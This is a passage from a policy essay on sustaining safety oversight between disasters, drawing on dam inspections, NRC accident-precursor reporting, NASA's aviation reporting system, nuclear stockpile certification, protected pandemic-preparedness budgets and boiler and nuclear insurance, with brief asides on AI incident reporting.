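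The reform has also left some long gaps. If consultants had already inspected a dam, its owner has until the end of 2038 to complete the first comprehensive assessment, almost 22 years after the Oroville failure. The lighter inspections in between cover less than the old five-yearly ones did. FERC had proposed to cancel all existing exemptions, some of them decades old, because it had not reconsidered them consistently. After the industry objected, it kept them and will decide case by case whether to withdraw any, which puts the burden of questioning them back on the regulator.

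In November 2025, FERC (2025) asked the public whether dam owners could carry out some maintenance, repairs and upgrades without case-by-case approval. Many small jobs probably do not need a federal decision. However, Oroville's owner patched the same spillway chute for decades as routine maintenance, and the patches kept failing, which was evidence of a problem underneath. If FERC exempts such work, it could still require owners to report any repair they have to repeat.

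## Standing duties to report and certify

Small failures, such as repeated repairs to a spillway, are far more common than disasters, so a duty to report them produces information between scheduled reviews even when there has been no accident. Some laws require a report whenever a certain kind of fault occurs. Others require a named official to make a statement on a fixed date even if nothing has happened, much as the captains of nuclear submarines must write to the director of Naval Reactors each quarter.

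### What American reactors must report

The operator of an American nuclear plant must send the NRC a written report when the plant departs from the conditions of its licence or a safety system fails, normally within 60 days. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, described compliance as "virtually absolute", because resident inspectors would readily notice an omission and the penalties are severe. But operators can report only what their staff have noticed, so the hole at Davis-Besse went unreported until workers found it. Operators also don't usually have to report the failure of one pump or generator if its duplicate still works.

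Since 1979 the NRC has searched these reports for precursors to core damage, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and may melt. A panel reviewing the first major study of reactor risk had recommended this in 1978, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it urgent.

Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). A first screening removed 141 of them. Analysts studied the other 24 and found nine precursors. They added a tenth because of an inspection finding about a failed emergency generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, for which the operator had filed no event report.

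### From a failed generator to a probability

Core damage usually requires several safeguards to fail in a row. The NRC has a computer model of each plant that lists these chains of failures and gives each step a probability, based largely on how similar equipment and crews have performed. To assess a real event, analysts set the probability of whatever went wrong to 1 and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

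Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. Two emergency diesel generators should start. If neither does, the crew must cool the reactor with a steam-driven pump and restore power in time. If the generators fail together once in 500 attempts, and the crew then fails once in 100, the chance of core damage is 0.00002. If one generator was already out for repair, and the other fails 3 times in 100, the chance rises to 0.0003, fifteen times higher.

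Analysts search a plant's other reports, up to a year back, for faults that overlapped. The NRC's separate process for rating inspection findings generally considers one lapse at a time, so it can miss overlapping faults.

Analysts can also assess a fault that no storm exposed. If a plant's risk of core damage is normally 0.00001 a year and rises to 0.00003 while a generator is broken, a three-month fault adds 0.00002 × 0.25, or five in a million. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* sets the threshold for a precursor at one in a million, though it can be higher for events such as an emergency shutdown. A "significant" precursor has a probability of at least one in a thousand. Before publishing each precursor analysis, analysts send it to the plant's owner, who has 30 days to comment.

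The most recent significant precursor listed in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) is Davis-Besse in 2002, at 0.006. The previous one, at 0.002, occurred in 1996, when a short circuit cut off outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant. A faulty breaker then kept one of its emergency generators from supplying power for almost two and a half hours.

### Adding the probabilities up

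To produce a yearly index, analysts add up the probabilities and divide by the number of years that all the reactors together have run. Suppose that 100 reactor-years produce three precursors, with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.00005:

(0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00005) / 100 = 0.0000125 per reactor-year

That is about one core-damage accident in 80,000 reactor-years. With 100 reactor-years and no accident, the rule of three could show only that the rate was probably below 0.03 per reactor-year. The precursors seem to provide far more information, but most of it comes from the model, so errors in the model's probabilities would make the result wrong too.

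The worst precursor in this example also contributes 80 per cent of the total. Real totals are similarly lopsided. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65 per cent of the risk that analysts attributed to the whole group. Between 1992 and 1997 the index varied almost fiftyfold, with a low of 0.0000006 and a high of 0.00003, according to *Status Report on Accident Sequence Precursor Program and Related Initiatives* (Travers, 1998). A single year's figure therefore depends heavily on whether one or two bad events happened that year.

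The first estimate, published in 1982, caused a dispute. It put the rate of severe core damage from 1969 to 1979 between 0.0017 and 0.0045 per reactor-year, according to the NRC. The 1975 risk study had put the chance of a core melt at about 0.00005. INPO, the industry's own inspection body, re-examined the 52 precursors that the 1982 study had ranked as most serious and reached lower figures for almost all of them. The 1982 study gave a 39 per cent chance of severe core damage for a 1975 cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, while INPO put it below 0.4 per cent.

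INPO also questioned adding actual failures to the probabilities of failure in events that had ended safely. Three Mile Island was the only severe core damage accident in 432 reactor-years, which alone gives a rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, found the study's ranking of precursors reasonable but regarded the total only as an "indicator" for comparing one period with another. They worked for the company that had done much of the original study, so they were not entirely independent. Their comparison of the two Browns Ferry estimates is still useful because it shows that both teams had drawn similar chains of events but put very different numbers into them.

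The sum also tends to run high because it counts some risks twice. Suppose an accident requires two safeguards to fail in the same year, and one fails in a tenth of years and the other in a hundredth. The chance of an accident is one in 1,000 a year. Over 1,000 years, analysts would see about 100 failures of the first safeguard, each with a 0.01 chance that the second had failed too. They would also see about ten failures of the second, each with a 0.1 chance that the first had failed too. Each group adds up to 1, so the total is 2, although the expected number of accidents is 1. If the accident happens and analysts include it with a probability of 1, as they did with Three Mile Island, the total is 3.

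Statisticians have proposed corrections for this. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* (Martz, 1998) compared the plain sum with three other formulas, but could not measure how wrong any of them was because nobody knows the true rate.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The models leave out some ways a reactor can be damaged, and Travers reported that about 15 per cent of the precursors from 1994 to 1996 involved events or conditions missing from the plants' own risk studies. *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that such estimates are biased towards optimism because they assume that safeguards are as likely to be working when trouble starts as at any other time, which is hard to justify in practice.

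Because these errors bias the sum in opposite directions, it is not a reliable estimate of the true accident rate. The ranking is more useful because it helps a regulator decide which of 165 reports deserve attention.

### Reading a falling count

Hunter reports that the 74 precursors of 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. Some of the long decline is probably real, because reactors now have fewer emergency shutdowns. But analysts have also changed what they count. They began using a numerical threshold with the events of 1987, and a later threshold excluded shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. Travers thought refinements to the models might also have lowered the counts, but the staff did not redo the old analyses because of the work involved. Sattison concluded that readers should not infer an overall trend in risk from the program's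 reports.

Hunter takes the lack of an upward trend since 2015 as a sign that the NRC's oversight is effective. With only 74 events, however, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate increase. Sixteen precursors in the three years to 2024 involved failed emergency diesel generators, matching the highest three-year total on record, from 1990 to 1992, when more reactors were running. These failures showed no statistically significant trend either.

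NRC staff cited the fall in precursors when they proposed cutting inspections in 2026. But analysts rely partly on inspection reports to find overlapping faults that operators did not have to report. Fewer inspections could therefore lower the precursor count even if the plants became no safer.

A hidden fault can also make a year look safer than it was. Analysts found only five precursors in 1997, the fewest for any year since 1970, and none with a probability above 0.0001. Yet acid deposits had already appeared on the reactor head at Davis-Besse. When a long-lasting fault is found, the NRC now adds its risk to the index for every year it existed, so the index for past years can rise.

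Reports also help only if someone has time to read them. The first precursor study had to sort through 19,400 reports, or more than 1,700 a year. Analysts later skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up on more recent ones, and did not finish the missing years until 1997. The NRC also left an event at a Missouri hospital unflagged in its radioactive materials files from fiscal year 2023 until July 2025, which it attributed to "staff oversight".

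Raising the reporting threshold gives analysts fewer reports to read but hides small failures that might form a pattern. Lawmakers face the same trade-off when they write incident-reporting rules for AI. Congress can also require reports less often. A 1995 law intended to eliminate federal reports cut the NRC's reports to Congress on serious events from four a year to one, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

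### Reports that pilots volunteer

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to hear about such escapes, but it also punishes pilots who break its rules. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the agency's view that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting a reporting system. So the FAA agreed to pay for the system and asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976, according to its newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*.

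A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may call to ask questions. They then remove details that could identify the person and return the strip, stamped with the date. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a breach of its rules in some other way, it can still record a violation. It will generally waive the penalty if the breach was not deliberate, the person has had no violation in the past five years, and the stamped strip proves that the report was made within ten days.

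A pilot who has made an honest mistake has a selfish reason to describe it. NASA publishes extracts from reports in a newsletter and alerts the FAA and others to hazards, so people who send reports can see that somebody reads them.

The system received about 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). That would be about 130,000 a year, some 800 times the number of event reports from nuclear plants. At that rate, most reports can probably get only a quick reading. Because people choose whether to report, analysts also cannot calculate how often a problem occurs. The immunity gives pilots more reason to report flying at the wrong altitude, which a controller may have seen on radar, than to report a confusing procedure that did not lead them to break a rule.

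Suppose that 200 errors occur at an airline in a year and crews report half of them, or 100. The next year the airline disciplines a pilot who reported an error. Errors rise to 300, but frightened crews report only 30 per cent of them. The airline now receives 90 reports, so a 50 per cent rise in errors looks like a 10 per cent fall.

The foundation's own program for charter operators shows how hard it can be to interpret a fall in reports. Monthly reports dropped from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, better training and safer flying as causes, but warned that operators' participation might have fallen. AIN (2025) thought lower participation was the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA's system had stayed high. The program averaged about 168 reports a month in the second half of the year. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*,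 the foundation still described the lower yearly volume as encouraging, but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

An organisation can check for under-reporting by comparing reports with records that the reporters do not control, such as radar tracks or flight data. If the errors in those records stay constant while reports of them fall, staff have probably become less willing to report.

### A signature every year

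The United States stopped explosive testing of nuclear weapons in 1992, so its weapons laboratories must assess ageing warheads without detonating one. President Clinton established a yearly certification in 1995, when he decided to seek a complete ban on tests, and Congress later wrote an annual assessment into law. The directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories must each assess the weapons they are responsible for and state whether an underground test is necessary to resolve any problem. The commander of US Strategic Command must do the same.

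Their reports go to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy by 1 December. The secretaries may add comments but must by law send the reports to the President unchanged. The President then forwards them to Congress.

As with a periodic safety review, the fixed date means that nobody has to justify raising the question, and a director cannot avoid it by staying silent. Signing by name also makes it harder for a director to claim later that somebody else was responsible, so he has a reason to question his staff before he signs.

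A signature offers little protection if managers can find someone else to sign. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, the booster manufacturer's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to fly. A company executive signed instead, and the NASA officials who made the final decision did not learn of the engineers' objections.

The stockpile law protects dissent better. Each director must set up a team, including experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the assessment. The director must summarise the team's findings in the report, so the President receives the objections along with the conclusion.

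The assessment still has weaknesses. Directors rely on computer models, laboratory experiments and the dismantling of sample warheads, and without a test nobody can check their overall judgement directly. They also have reasons both to understate and to overstate problems, because a call for a test would cause a political crisis, while a warning about ageing parts might bring their government-funded laboratories a larger budget. After many years of giving the same answer on testing, a director could also start signing the assessment out of habit.

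The law reduces that danger by requiring more than a yes-or-no answer. Directors must identify tests that might be useful even if they are not necessary, and disclose anything that limits their ability to judge the weapons. They can therefore record growing doubts before they are ready to call for a test.

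## Protected budgets

Drills, inspections and reviews depend on the people who set budgets. The director of a weapons laboratory, for example, can tell the President that a warhead is ageing, but somebody else decides whether to pay for new parts. A legislature that wants such work to continue through a quiet period can ring-fence its budget, which means reserving money for one purpose by law or contract so that nobody can easily cut or move it.

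Pandemic preparedness shows why a legislature might want to protect a budget. Governments spend heavily during an outbreak and cut back afterwards, a pattern that critics call "panic and neglect". *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives two economic reasons for the neglect. Preventing a pandemic benefits every country, whoever pays for it, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. Governments also tend to prefer immediate rewards to later benefits. Fan and colleagues put spending on preparedness at around $10 billion a year, compared with trillions in losses from Covid-19.

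### Two American grants

After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, the US government began paying state and local health departments to prepare for emergencies. Its Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has managed since 2002, support laboratories, disease tracking and the distribution of vaccines. They also pay all or part of the salaries of nearly 6,000 staff. A companion Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals and ambulance services plan together. The two programs awarded almost $900 million in the 2024 budget year, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026).

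Both grants have shrunk. Trust for America's Health (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns for more public health money, reports that the budget line containing the hospital program fell from $515 million in 2003 to $305 million in 2024, a cut of nearly two-thirds after inflation. *Nation's Chronic Lack of Investment in Public Health*, a press release the group issued through PR Newswire, reports that funding for the health department grants fell by just over a fifth between 2002 and 2022, or about half after inflation. Totals for these grants differ because some include related programs.

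Inflation accounts for much of the fall. Congress gave $735 million to the health department grants in 2023, 2024 and 2026. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a constant sum buys about 8 per cent less after three years and about 45 per cent less after twenty, without any member of Congress having to vote for a cut.

### The surge and the fall

While the standing grants shrank, Congress approved large one-time sums for each emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists these sums.

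| Emergency | One-off money for CDC |
|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | $2.0 billion |
| Ebola, 2014–15 | $1.8 billion |
| Zika, 2016 | $0.4 billion |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | $25.2 billion, plus more than $40 billion in grants that CDC managed for its parent department |

The $25.2 billion alone would fund the health department grants at their present level for 34 years. Some of the later drop in funding was sensible, because a country needs fewer vaccination clinics after a pandemic. But health departments had also used emergency money to build things they would need before the next pandemic. A program that sequences viruses to track their spread received $1.7 billion in 2021. When that money ran out in 2024, the program was due to return to its ordinary budget of $40 million a year. The government put more than $500 million into testing sewage for viruses, then proposed $20 million for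 2025. In 2023 Congress also took back unspent Covid money, including an estimated $1.5 billion from CDC.

Congress did raise CDC's main budget by 9 per cent in 2022 and 11 per cent in 2023, and has kept it at about $9.2 billion since. After inflation, though, the 2024 budget was only 4 per cent higher than in 2015.

The President asked Congress to halve CDC's budget for 2026, and the White House called the hospital grants wasteful. Texas receives more than $20 million a year from the grants. Its health department told Healthbeat that the state was unlikely to replace the money soon because its budget was final until August 2027 (*White House calls this 9/11-era fund wasteful*, 2025). Congress rejected most of the cuts, and *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that it gave the hospital program $307 million.

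The President's 2027 budget request would reduce CDC's main budget to $5.5 billion, partly by moving programs to other agencies. The cut is 18 per cent on CDC's like-for-like figures. Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) puts it at 31 per cent. Much of the difference probably comes from programs that the President would move and then shrink or close, which CDC's comparison does not fully count. The request would also reduce support for state and local preparedness.

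### The international money

The rest of the world has followed a similar course since Covid. In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up in 2018 to check on readiness for health crises, concluded that a decade of investment had not kept pace with pandemic risk. Its announcement, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), says that development aid has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach affected poor countries, compared with 17 months for Covid vaccines.

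Governments created the Pandemic Fund in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare between emergencies. It raised about $2 billion by the end of 2024, including $700 million from the United States, and awarded $855 million to 47 projects, according to The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025). The Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's handling of Covid, thinks poorer countries and international bodies need another $10 to $15 billion of outside money each year. In May 2025 the fund had pledges for half of the $2 billion it wanted for the next two years. Two-thirds of the pledged money was from the United States, which was withdrawing from global health work, and without it the fund would have had about a sixth of its target.

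### The odds over twenty years

A budget has to survive every year of a quiet period, and even a modest yearly risk adds up. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that politicians will gut a particular budget line. The chance that it survives twenty years is

(1 − 0.1)^20 = 0.12

or 12 per cent. The line is more likely than not to be gone within seven years. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.5 per cent.

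If we assume a 10 per cent chance of a budget cut each year and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster, the odds are about ten to one that the cut comes first. This calculation treats each year as independent, although a government hostile to a program usually stays in office for several years. Legislators can later restore the money, but they cannot quickly replace trained staff.

A law can improve these odds by giving people fewer chances to cut the money or by making each cut harder.

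### Yearly votes

The preparedness grants depend on yearly appropriations, which are the easiest kind of budget to cut. Congress can approve less money or let inflation reduce the grants' value. The executive can also withhold or cancel money that Congress has already approved. Any office funded by yearly appropriations faces the same risks, including one that tests AI models.

In March 2025 the US health department announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants managed by CDC. The grants supported laboratories and disease tracking as well as pandemic work. Courts blocked the cancellations for the states that sued. In a separate case, congressional auditors found that the National Institutes of Health had broken the law that limits when officials can withhold appropriated money (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis*, 2025).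 By May 2026 the department had cancelled 444 CDC grants with $5.8 billion still unspent.

CDC also lost about 28 per cent of its staff between late 2024 and May 2026, although its budget barely changed. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told the Trust that a line in a funding document "doesn't mean it's going to stay there". A law that protects only the size of a budget still lets officials dismiss the staff who would have spent it.

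Congress responded in the 2026 budget by writing its detailed spending tables for CDC into law. Previously they had appeared only in an accompanying statement, which agencies generally followed but did not have to. Congress also told the department to keep enough staff to carry out its legal duties, and to give the appropriations committees three days' notice before cancelling a grant. That may give a committee time to object, but it is too short for a health department to find other money. Katherine Wells, who runs public health in Lubbock, Texas, said six months' warning would have given her time to plan.

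The advantage of the yearly vote is that legislators can move money as threats change and have to look at the program at least once a year.

### Money for several years at once

A legislature can instead commit money for several years in one vote. With ten-year appropriations, a budget needs only two renewals in twenty years. If legislators refused each renewal 30 per cent of the time, the budget would have a 49 per cent chance of lasting, about four times its chance under yearly votes with a 10 per cent risk of refusal each time. The ten-year arrangement would be as fragile as the yearly one only if each renewal had a 65 per cent chance of failing. This comparison assumes that nobody takes the money back mid-term.

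Longer commitments also suit products that take years to develop. Project BioShield, which buys drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks, received $850 million in the 2026 budget. A company that wants to develop an anthrax drug may have no other large customer, so it has to guess how much money several future Congresses will provide. A longer commitment would remove some of that uncertainty.

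Multi-year funding can leave health departments short of money when it expires. The CDC expects to award $5 billion over five years to 107 health departments for staff, data systems and general management, mostly from one 2021 Covid relief law. The grant ends on 30 November 2027, and the departments may then have no money to pay the people they hired. Congress can also take back unspent money, as it did with other Covid funds in 2023, so a department that saves some of the grant for later years runs a greater risk of losing it.

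A safer arrangement would extend the budget by one year every year, so that the department always had five years of funding ahead. Legislators could still stop extending it, but the department would have five years' warning.

### Money that needs no yearly vote

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Prevention and Public Health Fund and wrote its yearly payments into permanent law. This makes the payments mandatory spending, so they continue without a new vote in Congress, unlike yearly appropriations.

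Even so, Congress has cut the fund repeatedly. Under the original law, its payments would have reached $2 billion a year by 2015, but now they won't reach that level until 2030. Trust for America's Health calculates that the fund will lose $12.95 billion of the $33 billion first promised for 2013 to 2029. Legislators used much of this money to offset the cost of other laws. A guaranteed payment years ahead is convenient to cut because doing so takes nothing from anybody today. Automatic spending cuts took another $87 million in 2026.

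Protecting the fund has also allowed Congress to cut other funding. CDC received $212 million more from the fund in 2026 than in 2025, but Congress reduced the agency's ordinary appropriation by $232 million. Much the same had happened in 2024, and by then the fund had replaced ordinary appropriations as the source of all $682 million for CDC's main vaccination program. The 2027 budget request proposes abolishing the fund.

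A ring-fenced fund can therefore stay intact while the total budget stays flat or falls. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum for the ordinary budget as well, although a later legislature could lower the minimum.

### Levies and standing funds

A levy keeps money out of the general budget. Cruise lines pay fees for CDC's inspections of their ships, just as reactor operators pay for most nuclear inspections. A government might similarly add a small charge to each litre of fuel and use the proceeds to keep emergency stocks of medicine and grain. A finance minister looking for savings would gain little by shrinking the stocks, because the money saved would not go to the general budget.

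The legislature could still lower the charge or transfer the fund's balance to other uses. Fuel companies would pay the charge every year, so they would have a steady reason to lobby against it. A charge fixed in cents per litre would also lose value with inflation and raise less as drivers switched to electric cars. Legislators would be most tempted to transfer the balance after a long quiet period, when it has had years to grow.

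A law that creates an emergency fund does not guarantee that the fund will have money. In the United States, the Infectious Diseases Rapid Response Reserve Fund, which Congress created in 2018, had $541 million available in March 2026. The older Public Health Emergency Fund has not received an appropriation for many years, and the Congressional Research Service found $56,508 in it.

For work that takes decades, such as raising sea walls, a law can combine a long-term fund with an independent commissioner who reports each year on what work is due and whether the money will cover it. The legislature would still vote on the payments and could reduce them, but it would have to depart from a published plan over the objections of an official whose job is to defend it. A minister who could dismiss the commissioner or leave the post empty could remove much of this protection without changing the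 fund.

Pandemic preparedness has had no protected fund. Its watchdog, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, could report shortfalls but had no money of its own to protect. The Board's mandate ends in 2026, and it has asked governments to set up a permanent, independent successor.

### What a ring-fence can lock in

Money reserved for one threat can stay restricted to it after the danger has shifted to another. Health departments, for example, could not easily use Covid emergency funds for mpox vaccination clinics, even while the two outbreaks overlapped. A fund for one named disease would keep that restriction in place for decades.

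A protected budget can also preserve spending on things that no longer work. Suppose a government buys $100 million of masks and drugs that last five years. To keep the stockpile usable, it has to replace a fifth of it every year, at a cost of $20 million. If the law protects funding for the warehouse but not for the replacements, officials can go on reporting a $100 million stockpile after everything in it has expired, because nobody opens the boxes in a quiet period.

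The best answer to both problems is to protect a capability, such as detecting an unknown virus within a week, and let managers change how they provide it. Puthiery Va, director of Maine's public health agency, values the five-year infrastructure grant because it is not tied to one disease. Stockpile managers can pass masks to hospitals before they expire, buy replacements, and have outsiders test samples of the stock without warning. Amanda Glassman of the Inter-American Development Bank, a member of a G20 pandemic finance panel, said at CSIS's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that governments should track results as well as spending.

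The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters who elect a government to spend more on schools may find that an earlier legislature has already committed the money. If every worthy cause had its own fund, a new government would have little left to decide. Defenders can reply that a later legislature can change the law, as Congress did with the Prevention Fund. The protection only requires it to do so openly, which seems fair where neglect would go unnoticed for years. This argument supports a few modest funds with fixed review dates, but it weakens as the protected share of the budget grows.

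### Disputes over the size of the gap

Judging whether a preparedness budget is large enough requires some idea of what preparedness should cost. In 2021 the G20 panel estimated that the world needed at least another $34 billion of public money a year, and claimed a return of 300 to one. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank put the gap at $31.1 billion. In 2025 the panel recommended that each country spend 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its national income on preparedness.

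Von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026), of the REPPARE research group at the University of Leeds, dispute these figures in *Closing the Deal*, arguing that the panel exaggerated both the danger and its cost. Better tests and laboratories now detect outbreaks that doctors would once have missed, so a rising count does not prove that the risk is rising. One study that the panel cited covered 72 outbreaks of diseases other than influenza over 57 years. Those outbreaks killed 17,232 people, 15,771 of them through Ebola and the related Marburg virus. The group also points out that the proposed sums are far larger than the $3.9 billion a year that the world spends on malaria, which kills more than 600,000 people annually.

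REPPARE's objections to the cost estimate are more technical. The panel relied on a 2023 paper by Rachel Glennerster and colleagues, who put average losses from future pandemics at about $700 billion a year. They based the frequency of severe epidemics on records from 1600 to 1945, before most people had access to antibiotics. They also valued every death at $1.3 million, regardless of age, and estimated lost output by fitting a line through only five outbreaks. The 1918 influenza killed far more people than Covid, but Covid cost the world more than twice as large a share of its output. REPPARE attributes the difference mainly to lockdowns, which governments could choose not to repeat.

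The criticisms of detection and of the five-point line are strong, but the group's own measure of the danger is much weaker. The group calculates that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of about 19,000 people a year, scaled to today's population, in the half-century before Covid. That was a quiet period, and the average leaves out Covid itself. Adding the 7.5 million Covid deaths reported to WHO and spreading the total over 55 years raises the average to about 154,000 a year, which is still well below the annual toll from malaria but eight times the group's figure.

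Elizabeth Cameron, an adviser to the panel who supports more spending, told the CSIS audience that the danger includes laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, which a count of past natural outbreaks cannot measure. Glassman, another supporter, described the cost estimates as a way to show countries the minimum they might need. REPPARE itself accepts that it is difficult to separate the damage done by a virus from the damage done by lockdowns, and that people might change their behavior in a pandemic even without orders to stay at home.

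Both sides have interests to consider. The Brownstone Institute, an American think tank critical of Covid lockdowns, supported the REPPARE study. The G20 panel's chairs include the head of Africa's disease control agency and the head of the board of CEPI, a partnership that funds vaccine development. Both organisations could benefit from the panel's advice.

Much of the disagreement is about how much harm the spending would prevent. If pandemics cost $700 billion a year on average, $34 billion of preparedness pays for itself by averting about 5 per cent of the damage. If the true average is a tenth of that, the program has to avert nearly half. Nobody has measured the share that preparedness averts. Governments could start to narrow the range by recording how quickly each country detects an outbreak and how long vaccines take to arrive, before and after the money is spent.

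## Insurers and mutual pools

An insurer has to price rare disasters at every renewal and loses money if the price is too low, so it has a reason to keep looking for danger in quiet periods. A finance minister, by contrast, can go for years without knowing how much harm pandemic preparedness averts. The insurer can make inspection a condition of cover, charge more when its engineers find neglect, and refuse to renew. Premiums pay for these inspections even in years without accidents.

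Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because people may take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's inspections and prices prevent more accidents than moral hazard causes.

### Steam boilers

After a disastrous boiler explosion in 1854, a public meeting led to the founding of Britain's Manchester Steam Users Association, which inspected boilers but did not insure them against explosions. In 1859 another company became the first to combine inspections with an insurance policy, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold the same combination in the United States.

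In January 1871 Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers, about a third of them from the inside. They found 431 defects and judged 163 dangerous, about one for every six boilers, according to a monthly report that HackerNoon reprinted as *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). The dangerous defects included 25 fractures and 14 burned plates.

Hartford learned far more from these findings than it could from its accident record. In April 1869, Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* carried the company's report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. By the rule of three, a month without an explosion among 2,500 boilers shows only that the yearly risk for each was probably below about 1.4 per cent.

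Whether the inspections reduced explosions is harder to show. Around the time of Hartford's founding, about 90 American boilers exploded each year. *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, published in Scientific American in March 1881, reported that Hartford's records list 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. Factories were installing many more boilers, so the rise does not mean that inspection failed. A fair test would compare insured and uninsured boilers of similar age and use, though owners who chose inspection may already have been more careful.

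Hartford's standards probably also influenced boilers it never insured. The company, now called HSB, says they quickly became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

### The nuclear layers

Boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn from its claims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts that nuclear insurers had no such history and that utilities were largely unwilling to build reactors without affordable cover. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what reactor owners must pay the public after an accident. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

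| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides |
|---|---|---|
| First | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Second | Every reactor owner, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in all |
| Beyond | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No set amount |

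Owners paid an average of about $1.5 million per site for the first layer in 2025. The second layer is a promise to pay, called a retrospective premium. It covers 95 reactors, including one at San Onofre in California that no longer runs.

If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the other $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $474 million, even if the accident happened at a plant it had never run. It could pay over two years, because the law limits the yearly bill to $24.7 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The company that had the accident would owe the same amount per reactor as the others.

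No American accident has reached the second layer. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

### Paying for a neighbour's accident

Price-Anderson covers harm to the public, not the cost of cleaning up the plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to afford the cleanup, so it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by the firms it insures, so those firms pay for one another's accidents.

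NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas plant set a premium of $4.785 million for a year and allowed NEIL to demand up to ten times that amount in addition. The rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL can demand up to ten additional premiums from every member. NEIL also employs nuclear engineers to help members prevent losses.

The shared bills give owners another reason to want one another to be careful, but give each owner little reason to act alone. If a $1 million repair at one reactor reduced the industry's expected second-layer payments by $2 million, it would be worthwhile for the industry, but each reactor's share of the saving would be only about $21,000. A body that acts for all the owners can collect the whole benefit, which helps explain why they support a mutual as well as INPO, their own inspectorate.

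NEIL's strongest sanction is refusing to insure a plant. The owner would then need another insurer for the required property cover, and at present there is none.

Higher premiums are a weaker sanction. ANI's inspectors give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to its premium. Trout reports that this rating correlates with the NRC's reports and with INPO's usually private safety index. This suggests that the insurer's engineers notice much the same weaknesses as other inspectors, but it does not prove that a poor INPO rating raises the premium. A 50 per cent surcharge on the average site premium would be $750,000, which is less than a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns in a day from selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour. Managers probably worry more about explaining a surcharge to their board than about paying it.

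NEIL, ANI and INPO were all operating while acid ate into the reactor head at Davis-Besse, which shows that owners can miss a hidden fault even when they have good reasons to watch one another.

### Prices without claims

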